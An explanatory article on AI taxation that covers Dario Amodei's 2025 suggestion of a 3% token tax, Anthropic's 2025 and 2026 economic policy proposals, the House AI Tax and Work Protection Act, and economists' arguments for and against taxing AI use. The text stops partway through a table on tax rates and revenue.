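# Dario Amodei's token tax suggestion and Anthropic's economic policy proposals

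## What Amodei suggested and what Anthropic now proposes

A token tax is a tax on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Dario Amodei, chief executive and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested one in May 2025 as a way to share the gains from AI if it put large numbers of people out of work. AI companies would pay the government about 3% of the revenue they earn from the use of their models, and the government would redistribute the money. Anthropic has since published *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a list of policy ideas that came mostly from outside experts, and its own Economic Policy Framework (2026) for the United States. Both include taxes on AI use, but in the framework such a tax is one of several options, and Anthropic reserves it for unemployment above historical peaks.

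Amodei was vice-president of research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, before leaving to start Anthropic. The company sells access to its Claude models, which write text and computer code and can carry out whole tasks. Much of its business comes from companies. In April 2026 Anthropic had more business customers than OpenAI for the first time, according to data from the corporate-card company Ramp reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

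Many of these customers pay by the token. A token is a small unit of text or other data that a model processes, often a word or part of a word. The provider charges for both the tokens that go into the model and the tokens that come out. One consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month.

### The interview of May 2025

The forecast and the tax suggestion both come from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), an interview published on 28 May 2025. Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He attached no probability to this. Unemployment of 10% would be typical of a severe recession, and the United States has not had 20% unemployment since the 1930s.

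The forecast was based on an expected change in how companies use AI. Anthropic's data at the time showed people using models mainly for help with their own work. Amodei expected companies to move towards handing the work over entirely, perhaps within two years. Employers would stop creating jobs, then stop filling vacant ones, and finally replace existing staff with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In one scenario he described, the economy grows by 10% a year and the government balances its budget while a fifth of people have no job. The tax is aimed at that scenario in particular, in which there would be plenty of income to share but not everyone would still receive a share through wages.

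Axios listed the tax last among possible responses, after public warnings, better data, help for workers in using AI and briefings for Congress. Amodei expected the eventual solution to include higher taxes on "people like me" and perhaps a tax aimed specifically at AI companies. Under his token tax, the government would receive perhaps 3% of the revenue an AI company earned each time a customer used its model. Amodei conceded that this was not in his economic interest but called it a reasonable solution. Axios added that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as he expected. At 3%, each trillion raised would require about $33 trillion of taxable revenue.

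The admission deserves some weight because chief executives seldom propose taxes on their own products. But a tax on every AI company would leave Anthropic's position among its American competitors much the same, and warning that AI is powerful also advertises it. Amodei was aware of the second objection. He said that critics accuse AI companies of hype, and he asked them to consider what follows if the companies are right.

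Amodei also worried about democracy, which he thinks depends on ordinary people having leverage because they create economic value. Redistributing the proceeds of a 3% tax would give them income but would not restore that leverage.

### A share of revenue or a sum per token

Amodei's token tax is a percentage tax: it takes a share of the price, so it does not depend on counting tokens. A per-unit tax takes a fixed sum for each unit sold, whatever the price. Writers on the subject use "token tax" for either. The abstract of an INET Oxford seminar by the Oxford researcher Lucas Irwin, *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration* (2026), defines token taxes as point-of-sale surcharges on inference (running a trained model), which covers both designs. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists an "AI revenue tax" and a "token tax" as separate options, and Amodei's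 suggestion fits the first.

The difference matters when prices change. If a million tokens cost $10, a 3% tax takes 30 cents, the same as a per-unit tax of 30 cents per million tokens. If the price then falls to $1, the percentage tax takes 3 cents, but the per-unit tax still takes 30 cents, which is now 30% of the price. As prices fall, the per-unit tax therefore takes a growing share of the price unless the government keeps adjusting it.

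The two taxes also treat free use differently. Under Amodei's version, a company owes nothing on use that nobody pays for, so free chatbot accounts and the company's internal use of its own models would go untaxed. A tax on each token processed would cover both unless the law exempted them.

Most of what a legislature would need to know was missing from the interview:

- The rate was "perhaps" 3%, and Amodei did not explain how he had arrived at it.
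- The base was revenue from model use, which leaves open whether flat-price subscriptions count, and whether an American tax would cover sales abroad.
- The payer was apparently the AI company. But companies can raise their prices, and many software firms buy access to a model in order to resell it inside their own products, so the same use could bear the tax twice.
- The money was for redistribution "in some way".

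This was an idea floated in conversation, and it is fairer to judge it as one than as a tax proposal.

### The list of October 2025

Anthropic first wrote about the subject on 14 October 2025. *Preparing for AI's economic impact* grouped nine categories of policy by the scenario in which each might make sense.

The first four were for nearly all scenarios: grants to employers who train workers (the think tank American Compass suggests $10,000 a year), better tax treatment of training costs, closing corporate tax loopholes, and faster permits for data centres and power supply. Two more were for moderate scenarios, in which AI causes measurable wage declines and job losses for large parts of the workforce. One was aid for displaced workers modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American scheme for people who lose their jobs to imports. The other was "taxes on compute or token generation"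 (compute means the chips and computing power behind AI). For fast-moving scenarios, Anthropic listed sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI, value-added taxes, and new sources of revenue such as a low-rate tax on business wealth.

The token tax entry drew on the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who see a case for taxing tokens sold to end users while humans remain the economy's main consumers, and for taxing compute if AI systems take over that role. Elsewhere, the list mentions AI taxes as a way to fund other proposals. Anthropic named taxes on AI consumption as one possible source of money for the training grants, which are listed under the mildest scenario. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning, who designed the adjustment programme, put its initial cost at about $700 million a year and suggested that a tax on the AI-driven revenues of very highly valued firms could pay for its expansion.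 So in October 2025 Anthropic was prepared to discuss taxing AI even if job losses fell well short of a catastrophe.

Anthropic discussed the proposals but wrote that they did not necessarily represent its own positions. For its own part, it said only that taxes of this kind "deserve serious study," even though they would directly reduce its revenue and profits. It no longer mentioned the 3% figure.

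### The two essays of 2026

Amodei returned to taxation in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a roughly 20,000-word essay on the dangers of advanced AI. He repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs and discussed possible defences, several of them private. Companies could use AI to do more with the same staff, reassign employees whose work disappeared, and perhaps keep paying people whose labour they no longer needed. Wealthy individuals could give more away, as Anthropic's co-founders had done in pledging 80% of their wealth. But Amodei thought that such a large macroeconomic problem would eventually require government action, and that the natural response was progressive taxation, either general or aimed specifically at AI companies.

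A progressive tax takes a larger share from those who have more. A flat 3% tax on revenue takes the same share from a struggling start-up as from the market leader, and customers may bear part of it through higher prices. The January argument thus points towards a different kind of tax, because Amodei had moved from the revenue of companies to the fortunes of their owners. John D. Rockefeller's wealth came to about 2% of American output in the Gilded Age. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had around $700 billion. Amodei thought personal fortunes in the trillions possible. *Anthropic CEO warns tech titans not to dismiss the public's AI concerns* quotes him as saying, in an interview about the essay, that he did not mean "the tax policies of old" and had in mind a world with trillionaires.

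Amodei's moral argument was that extreme inequality justifies a more robust tax policy. His pragmatic argument, addressed to billionaires, was that if they do not support a good version of the tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". He answered the usual objection that taxes slow growth by writing that in an economy growing by 10–20% a year, the concentration of wealth would be a greater danger than any loss of innovation. That reply depends on such growth, so it offers little support for taxing AI in an ordinary economy, and Amodei did not claim that it did.

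The essay does not say what a well-designed tax would look like, and it gives no rate or base. Amodei wrote that he did not support poorly designed tax policies, and elsewhere in the essay he criticised "poorly designed wealth taxes" as a misdirected product of public anger. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found the remedies more newsworthy than the warnings, but also observed that the essay worked as marketing for a company that sells itself on safety.

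The second essay, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, appeared on 10 June 2026, together with the framework. He put better measurement first, incentives to keep people in work second and, if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, large-scale income support third. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could then draw on "taxes on relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, the tax on profits from selling assets. The essay does not mention a token tax. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) opened by reporting that Amodei had called on governments to tax AI companies. Fortune (2026) wrote more cautiously that basic income "could be" financed in this way. Fortune's wording is closer to the essay, which makes the tax conditional and offers an alternative.

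### The Economic Policy Framework

The framework is Anthropic's fullest statement of its own proposals. It has three tiers, arranged by the severity of job losses, with the unemployment rate as the main trigger. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages, underemployment, participation in the labour force and labour's share of national income, since people can keep their jobs while their pay and security decline. It also proposes preparations before any of the tiers: better official statistics, reporting requirements for AI companies, a small government unit to follow AI's effects on the economy, and repairs to the ageing computer systems that pay unemployment benefits.

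**Tier 1** covers unemployment of about 5%. The headline figures look normal at that level, but workers may be losing and changing jobs faster than they can adapt. Anthropic's main proposal is a capital account for every American, an investment fund owned by the individual. The federal government already provides accounts for children, seeded at birth. Anthropic would make these permanent and extend them first to young adults entering work and to workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, then to everyone of working age. Holders could draw on the money to retrain or relocate. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the framework, the accounts can currently hold only index funds. Anthropic would allow them to hold equity in AI companies. It admits that the accounts would not help people who lose their jobs soon. They belong in the first tier because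 investments need years to compound.

Several smaller measures accompany the accounts, and Anthropic is frank about the evidence for them:

- Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who take a worse-paid job after losing their old one. American evidence suggests that it can pay for itself; studies in Canada and Germany are less encouraging.
- Retention tax credits reward companies that move workers into new roles when they adopt AI. They can also keep unproductive firms alive and invite fraud.
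- Training grants have a mixed record, with better results for short programmes tied to particular employers and sectors.
- Easier entry to licensed occupations and better job-matching services complete the tier. The known effects of job matching are modest.

**Tier 2: about 10% unemployment.** Unemployment insurance would become the main instrument. Since 1970 a federal programme has extended benefits when a state's unemployment is high. But its triggers can respond late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests an automatic trigger that is the same in every state. Monthly "basic needs" payments would go to people who have exhausted their benefits, and to new entrants who have searched for some time without finding work. Those who take jobs in fields short of workers, such as health care or child care, would receive more.

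This tier also contains the proposal that would affect AI companies' customers most directly. If disruption happened faster than the economy could adapt, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives to manage the pace at which firms displace workers. The rules would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slows down alone loses its market to the others. The framework does not specify what the rules would require. The tier also includes no new tax, even though 10% unemployment was the low end of Amodei's May 2025 forecast.

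**Tier 3** covers unemployment above historical peaks, when the task is to replace income for a large part of the workforce over many years. Benefits would last longer and gradually converge on a common floor, since it becomes harder to justify paying people in proportion to a wage they last earned years ago. Wage insurance would also become more generous and last longer. Anthropic expects to phase out some tools from the first two tiers, because measures that tie income to employment could do harm when people may need income that doesn't depend on having a job.

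Here the framework reaches taxation. The United States taxes labour more heavily than capital. If income moves from wages to profits, the government therefore collects a shrinking share of a growing economy while its spending on income support rises. Anthropic concludes that new revenue will be necessary and names four possible sources:

- a higher capital gains tax;
- broad taxes on consumption;
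- levies on AI use, "measured by tokens, compute, or revenue";
- "digital dividends", payments to the public out of taxes on the digital sector.

The money could support a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund that invests in AI, shares for workers in AI enterprises, or much larger capital accounts. Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this scenario" and wants to fund research on them first. It also says it is "ready and willing" to pay its "fair share" of whatever tax is chosen, but doesn't say how large that share would be.

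Since October 2025, the token tax has moved from a collection of other people's recommendations to a document that contains Anthropic's own. But in June it was proposed for the most extreme scenarios, rather than the moderate ones as in October. Its design is also less definite than it was in the interview, because the levy could be measured by tokens, compute or revenue, and each would be a different tax.

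How remote the conditions are depends on which unemployment peak Anthropic means, and the framework gives no number. American unemployment came close to 15% in April 2020 and averaged roughly 25% in 1933. The upper half of Amodei's 10–20% range would cross a threshold set at the 2020 figure. The Depression figure fits better with Anthropic's phrase "never before sustained", but it is above his whole range, so his forecast could come true without reaching the tier that contains the tax he proposed in response.

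### Statements since June 2026

Anthropic has kept to the framework. Its *Scenarios for our Economic Future* (2026), an interactive model of the American economy in 2030, links to the framework for the steps to take. In that model, unemployment stays within its historical range even when AI doubles the normal rate of growth, which again places the third tier at the far end of what the company considers possible. At the start of September, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that a House bill would tax AI tokens to pay for jobs if AI causes mass unemployment.

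Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, then gave the tax a second purpose at a Harvard forum on 23 September, an event also covered in The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). He described a token tax as a way to discourage excessive adoption of AI and compared it to a tax on carbon or tobacco, according to Zhao's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic's chief economist looks ahead to the AI future* (2026). The reasoning is that a firm that automates a job keeps the savings, while the displaced worker and the public bear much of the cost. Wallstreetcn's summary of the same remarks, *Anthropic's chief economist: AI could send labour's share plunging* (2026), adds that he thought more research was necessary.

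In the 2025 interview, Amodei suggested the tax as a way to raise money, and a tax with that purpose should discourage use as little as possible. A tax modeled on tobacco taxes is meant to discourage use, so it collects less the better it works. A 3% rate might suit the first purpose but be far too low for the second. Anthropic has not said which purpose it would design a tax for.

The company's position also changed in the autumn, when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Directors of such a company have more room than most to accept a tax that costs shareholders money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's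 IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the document gives little space to the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, drew ten main points from a close reading, on matters such as governance, finances and safety, but none on the taxation of AI.

Mowshowitz's figures allow a rough estimate of the sacrifice that Amodei acknowledged in 2025. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. If the company had passed none of the tax on to customers, a 3% tax on all of that revenue would have cost it about $500 million, more than a quarter of its adjusted operating profit for the period.

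## The case for taxing AI use

Supporters of a tax on AI use argue that governments depend on taxing wages, that the tax code favours machines over people, that companies which profit from job losses should help pay for them, and that AI use is practical to tax because it is already metered. Members of Congress have included most of these arguments in a bill, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act.

### Wages and the tax base

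About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, mainly income and payroll taxes, according to Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator and supports the bill. If a company replaces $1 million of wages with AI and keeps the savings as profit, national income may not fall, but the government collects less tax because capital is taxed more lightly than labour.

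Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government could collect from wages, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of national income and ε reflects how far the taxable wage base shrinks in response to tax. If ε is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the ceiling is 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, and 18% when it receives 80%. Federal taxes on labour are now roughly 13% of GDP, below both ceilings. But if wages were only a fifth of income, the government would have to take about 65% of them to collect the same share of GDP, compared with a little over 20% today.

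This is a good argument for new revenue if wages do lose ground, but a higher capital gains tax would also raise it. Supporters therefore need a further reason to tax AI use in particular. Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, argues that employers may dismiss workers well before AI companies make a profit, and a company without profits pays no corporate income tax. Ramzanali said in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no profits, although Anthropic has since reported an adjusted operating profit. Irwin and colleagues argue that a tax on consumers' use of AI, unlike a tax on capital, does not reduce the incentive to save and invest.

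### Payroll tax and the price of a machine

In August 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called for taxes on AI tokens and robots in *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026). An employer pays payroll tax on a worker's earnings but can usually deduct the cost of a robot immediately. "The tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines," Gates wrote, as quoted in Fortune (2026).

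The payroll tax is the stronger part of this argument. Employers can deduct wages immediately too, so a fast write-off mainly gives machines the same tax treatment as workers. Payroll tax has no equivalent for machines. On a salary of $60,000, the employer and the worker each pay $4,590. If the company spends the $60,000 on tokens instead, no payroll tax is due.

A 3% token tax on that spending would come to $1,800, about two-fifths of the employer's payroll tax. Osmonbekov reported that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would be willing to pay 10% on its token use. A tax at that rate would exceed the employer's payroll tax. But if AI did the same work for $10,000, the employer would save more than $50,000, and even a 10% tax would reduce that saving by only $1,000. A token tax can correct a bias in the tax code, but it will not save many jobs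 where AI is much cheaper than the worker.

Gates said the tax system needs a change "greater than any in my lifetime", according to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026).

### Making AI companies pay for lost jobs

Casar's main argument in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) is that the companies that stand to make billions from layoffs should pay for new jobs. Businesses justify their spending on AI by promising to spend less on labour, and AI companies advertise their products on that basis. Because the tax would rise with AI use, revenue would grow with the need for it.

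He accepted that a tax might slow the adoption of AI and called this "a feature as much as a bug", since workers would have longer to adapt. He replied to those who doubt that mass unemployment is coming that he would rather build a jobs programme that proves unnecessary than need one and not have it. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued in support of the bill that the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about job losses.

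Booth's point is only partly right. A tax on AI revenue also applies to AI that makes existing workers more productive, so an AI boom without layoffs would still raise plenty of money. The tax is only loosely linked to responsibility, because it would apply equally to AI that a hospital buys to help its nurses and AI that a call centre buys to replace its staff. The call centre would keep the saved wages and contribute only if the AI company raised its prices.

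### Taxing AI where people use it

AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. Irwin and colleagues propose adding a percentage to that bill, with the money going to the customer's country, and exempting AI companies with revenue below a threshold. A multinational can avoid taxes on profit by recording its profits in a low-tax country, but the tax on a customer in Greece would go to Greece wherever the model runs. Countries without large AI companies would therefore receive a share.

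The United States might retaliate. It threatened tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, because a large bloc is harder to intimidate.

They also consider how a company might cheat. It has reason to overstate its token count to customers and understate it to the tax authorities. Cloud companies, whose computers run many of the models, would therefore check the count in up to three stages:

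1. In a black-box audit, the cloud company compares the reported count with its own records, without seeing how the model works inside.
2. If that fails, the AI company pays a "norm" rate based on average use of that type of model, with separate rates for different languages. Norway has taxed oil companies on a similar principle.
3. As a last resort, outside auditors inspect the process by which the model generated its output. This is a white-box audit.

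Irwin and colleagues call the first two stages unsolved problems, which leaves only the white-box audit for now. They expect this audit to be much harder to put into law because it exposes companies' intellectual property. Their high rating of the tax for auditability therefore reflects what they hope research will achieve. The scheme also has a gap when a business runs a freely available model on its own machines, because no cloud company is there to keep records. Their suggestions for closing this gap include an international register of advanced chips.

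A simpler tax, set as a share of the price, would avoid much of this. Officials could check invoices and accounts, as they do for sales taxes, and token counts would hardly matter. They would become important if the tax also covered use that nobody pays for.

A more basic difference from the Casar and Gates proposals is that Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption. They would exempt AI that one business sells to another, to avoid distorting production. But an employer who replaces staff with AI is usually a business customer, so their tax would not change the incentive that Gates describes. It would also miss much of Anthropic's revenue.

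### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Casar introduced H.R. 10044 on 6 August 2026 with fellow Democrats Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. The bill would tax companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT. Some research and non-profit uses would be exempt, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*.

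The bill has a special rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that deploys one would pay if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Officials would have to decide whether the company had adopted the model to save on labour, which the company could easily deny.

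While unemployment is at or below 5%, a company would owe the larger of two amounts each year:

- 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process;
- 3% of its revenue from AI services, including certain dealings with affiliated companies.

Both are percentage taxes, so the effective rate would not climb as tokens became cheaper.

In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar said the tax has a revenue base as well as a token base because a company might escape a tax on tokens by changing what counts as a token. In May he had suggested measuring computing power alongside tokens for the same reason.

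The token base may also cover free use. Suppose a company processes tokens worth $90 billion at market prices but gives so many away that it earns only $50 billion. It would owe $1.5 billion based on revenue or $1.8 billion based on tokens, and would pay the larger amount. The token amount is larger when more than a third of a company's output, by value, is not paid for. This assumes that the base is all tokens processed, as PolicyRisk describes it. Casar's office refers only to tokens sold, and on that reading the base would exclude free use.

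Both tax rates rise according to formulas in the bill when U-4 exceeds 5%. U-4 is an official measure of unemployment. The headline rate counts jobless people who have recently looked for work, and U-4 adds those who have stopped looking because they believe there is none for them. It is usually a few tenths of a percentage point higher than the headline rate.

The tax would rise in any recession, even one that AI didn't cause. In April 2020, AI companies would have faced a much higher tax because of the pandemic. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax, but only in an extraordinary national emergency.

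All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor, named after the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Depression. The new agency would award competitive grants to states, cities, tribes, schools, unions and non-profit organisations to hire people in 17 fields, including child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health insurance comparable to that of federal employees, and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. People, rather than AI, would have to do the main duties. Up to a fifth of the money each year could pay for training.

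Casar prefers jobs to cash payments. He told The New York Times that he found a small universal basic income "dystopic" because Americans want to contribute. He compared training alone to offering swimming lessons on the Titanic.

The bill has not advanced far. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) was referred to the committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means. Ro Khanna of California joined the sponsors on 20 August, and PolicyRisk lists no votes. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Public support for taxing AI may be stronger than this record suggests. In an October poll cited by Ramzanali, 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies.

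Anthropic has not publicly taken a position on the bill. Osmonbekov asked the company in September whether it supported the proposed AI taxes and received no answer. The 3% rate matches Amodei's suggestion, but Casar would start collecting the tax at today's level of unemployment. Under its framework, Anthropic would consider a levy on AI use only if unemployment rose above historical peaks.

### How much the tax would raise

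The sums are currently small. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in late November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal, and 3% of that is $1.5 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion is equivalent to about $67 billion a year.

| Taxable revenue per year | Yield at 3% |
|---|---|
| $50 billion (about OpenAI's current rate) | $1.5 billion |
| $67 billion (Anthropic's third quarter, annualised) | $2 billion |
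| $117 billion (both companies) | $3.5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $30 billion |
| $33 trillion | $1 trillion |

The last row tests the statement in Axios' 2025 interview with Amodei that the tax could raise trillions of dollars. American GDP was about $31 trillion in 2025, so raising even $1 trillion in a year would require AI revenue larger than GDP. That is not strictly impossible, because GDP leaves out sales from one business to another, which make up much of the AI market, and an American tax might cover sales abroad. But even if the economy grew by 10% a year for a decade, as in Amodei's scenario, it would reach about $80 trillion, and AI companies would need revenue equal to two-fifths of that.

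Axios did not give a time period, so the statement could refer to a total over many years. At $1 trillion of annual revenue, about eight times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, a 3% tax would take 33 years to raise $1 trillion. Raising "trillions" at that rate would therefore require either decades or an economy in which AI companies receive a large part of all spending.

The $3.5 billion from the two companies would pay for the $700 million displaced-worker scheme on Anthropic's 2025 list five times over, but if shared among all Americans, it would come to about $10 each.

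Casar's jobs programme is much more expensive. If each job cost $70,000 a year including benefits, $3.5 billion would pay for 50,000 of them. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so offsetting a one-point rise in unemployment would take 1.7 million jobs and cost about $120 billion a year. That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue. Casar could reply that AI companies would be much larger by the time they had put so many people out of work. If their taxable revenue reached $1 trillion, a 12% tax would be enough. His promise to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them depends on rapid growth in AI revenue and a tax rate well above 3%.

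### Other ways to share the gains

Ramzanali lists 34 possible taxes, on everything from data centres and chips to layoffs and inheritances, and does not recommend one over the others. Several senators have chosen targets other than tokens:

- Elizabeth Warren proposed a tax on the energy that data centres use, along with a wealth tax, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).
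- Ron Wyden would end tax breaks for data centres and tax their operators' gross receipts, with help for displaced workers as a priority for the money, as Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reported.
- Brian Schatz came closest to Amodei's idea with a draft tax on AI companies' revenue, described by Kumaresan (2026), in *AI Tax Coming?*. A companion bill would start an automatic government response if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two consecutive quarters.
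- Mark Kelly's bill combines AI and digital advertising taxes on the largest technology companies to fund worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*.
- Mark Warner would draw on AI infrastructure for a worker transition fund. The text of his bill, U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), expressly rules out taxing AI use directly.

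Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would give the public part ownership of AI companies. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on those with annual sales above $200 million, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A public fund would hold the shares permanently, vote them, and pay out up to 5% of their average value each year. Sanders estimated the first dividends at about $1,000 per person. Paying that to 340 million people would take $340 billion a year, which at the 5% limit would require a fund worth $6.8 trillion. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies do not yet make the profits that would fund dividends. OpenAI has proposed a milder version, a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Either fund would let the public gain from rising share prices, whereas a token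 tax would raise money from sales even when the companies are losing money.

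## The case against a token tax, and the replies

Economists' main objection to a token tax is that it applies to every buyer, including the many businesses that use AI to produce other goods and services.

### Taxing what businesses buy

An intermediate input is something a business buys to make something else, such as flour for a bakery. In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government able to tax consumers' purchases should generally not tax these inputs, even if it wants to redistribute income. Suppose AI can do a job for $100 and a worker can do it for $101. A 3% tax raises the price of AI to $103, so the company hires the worker. The job now costs $1 more than necessary, and the government has collected nothing. A tax on the finished product would have raised money without affecting the choice between AI and the worker.

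According to a New York Times article excerpted by TaxProf Blog, economists such as Lee Lockwood would, for example, tax someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter but not someone who uses it to build an advertising campaign.

The tax can also apply twice to the same use of AI. Suppose a model company charges a software company $100 to use its model, and the software company sells the resulting product to a household for $200. If the law treats both as sellers of AI, each owes 3% of its price. A value-added tax (VAT) avoids this because each company charges tax on its sales but subtracts the tax it has paid to suppliers.

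| | 3% tax on every AI sale | 3% VAT |
|---|---|---|
| Model company, on its $100 sale | $3 | $3 |
| Software company, on its $200 sale | $6 | $6 − $3 credit = $3 |
| Total | $9 | $6 |
| Share of the final price | 4.5% | 3% |

A single company that did both jobs would owe $6 under either tax, so the tax on every sale favours large integrated companies over independent software firms. A credit for resellers would remove the double charge, but it would not help the advertising agency, which uses the AI itself and has no AI sale to set the credit against. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) therefore recommends exempting sales between businesses.

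Some politicians have instead proposed that employers pay. Tom Steyer, while running for governor of California, said his token tax would apply to large-scale corporate use and not to consumers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed a fee on companies' use of AI.

Supporters of the tax have a serious argument. The extra $1 in the example is wasted only if the worker could have earned $101 elsewhere, which they doubt. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), by Korinek and Lockwood, describes a related result by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. A company that adopts technology to replace labour ignores the effect on other workers' wages. If redistributing income afterwards is costly, the government can do better by discouraging such technology, even if this makes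 the economy somewhat less efficient. The same reasoning applies to taxes on tokens.

But a token tax also falls on AI that helps workers. Korinek and Stiglitz also found that efforts to steer technology stop working once labour has lost most of its value, which is close to the situation Anthropic now reserves the tax for. Their argument therefore supports a tax during the transition more than one that begins after mass unemployment.

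Albrecht (2026) points out in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that the economic loss from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate. A 12% tax would raise at most four times as much as a 3% tax on the same sales, but the loss would be about 16 times as large. The objection is still correct at 3%, but the damage would probably be modest.

### Tokens as a measure of value

Mark Cuban, the investor and television personality, has proposed a tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens. He thinks it could raise $10 billion a year to reduce the federal debt, according to the cryptocurrency news site TodayOnChain. At 50 cents, raising that much would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year.

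In a detailed reply summarised in The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026), the economist David Friedman argues that the tax would be the same whether a million tokens produced spam or valuable legal analysis. Providers also divide text into tokens differently. Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as English for the same content, and some less common languages take 10 to 15 times as many, so speakers of these languages would pay more tax for the same answer.

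Falling prices are a bigger problem. Cuban's 50-cent tax would go from 5% of a $10 price to 50% of a $1 price. Friedman puts the fall in token prices at roughly 200-fold a year for two years. At that pace, a $10 price would drop to 5 cents within a year, and the tax would be ten times the price. Customers' bills have not fallen so steadily, and The AI Daily Brief itself reported in May 2026 that token prices were rising. A legislature would have to keep adjusting the tax, possibly both up and down.

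A fixed sum per token makes more sense than a percentage tax if the aim is to reduce waste, which is part of Cuban's aim. According to the blog Streetwise Professor, Meta's employees used 60–73 trillion tokens in one month, at an estimated cost of $221 million, because they were competing for places on an internal leaderboard. Cuban's tax would have added $30–37 million to that bill, while a 3% tax would have added less than $7 million.

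Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office who now runs the American Action Forum think tank, doubts that anyone can define a token well enough to tax it. He told Bloomberg Government that digital units can be divided and rearranged without limit. Yet AI companies already bill by the token, and economists have begun using tokens to track AI's spread through the economy, as Rosalsky (2026) reports in *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age*. Unlike a kilowatt-hour, however, a token is not a standard unit, because each AI company defines its own.

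Amodei's percentage tax avoids all of this, but it creates two other opportunities for avoidance:

- **Bundling.** Suppose an office software subscription costs $30 a month and the AI assistant in it is worth $20. The tax should be 60 cents. If the seller attributes only $5 of the price to AI, it owes 15 cents.
- **Sales between affiliates.** A model company could sell $100 of model use to its own subsidiary for $10, which cuts the tax from $3 to 30 cents. The subsidiary then sells the result as ordinary software.

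H.R. 10044 tries to limit this with a second tax base and a rule on affiliates. Tax authorities have long dealt with both tricks, though they don't always win. Friedman's criticisms nearly rule out a tax of a fixed sum per token, but for Amodei's version they amount to fairly ordinary disputes about prices.

### Slowing AI and raising money

Tracy Gordon and Elena Spatoulas Patel of the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, object in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that supporters want the tax both to slow AI down and to raise a lot of money, and that these goals are incompatible. A tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down.

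Suppose, for example, that AI sales would be $100 billion without a tax and that each percentage point of tax would reduce them by $1 billion. The actual effect of a tax on sales is unknown.

| Tax rate | Remaining sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
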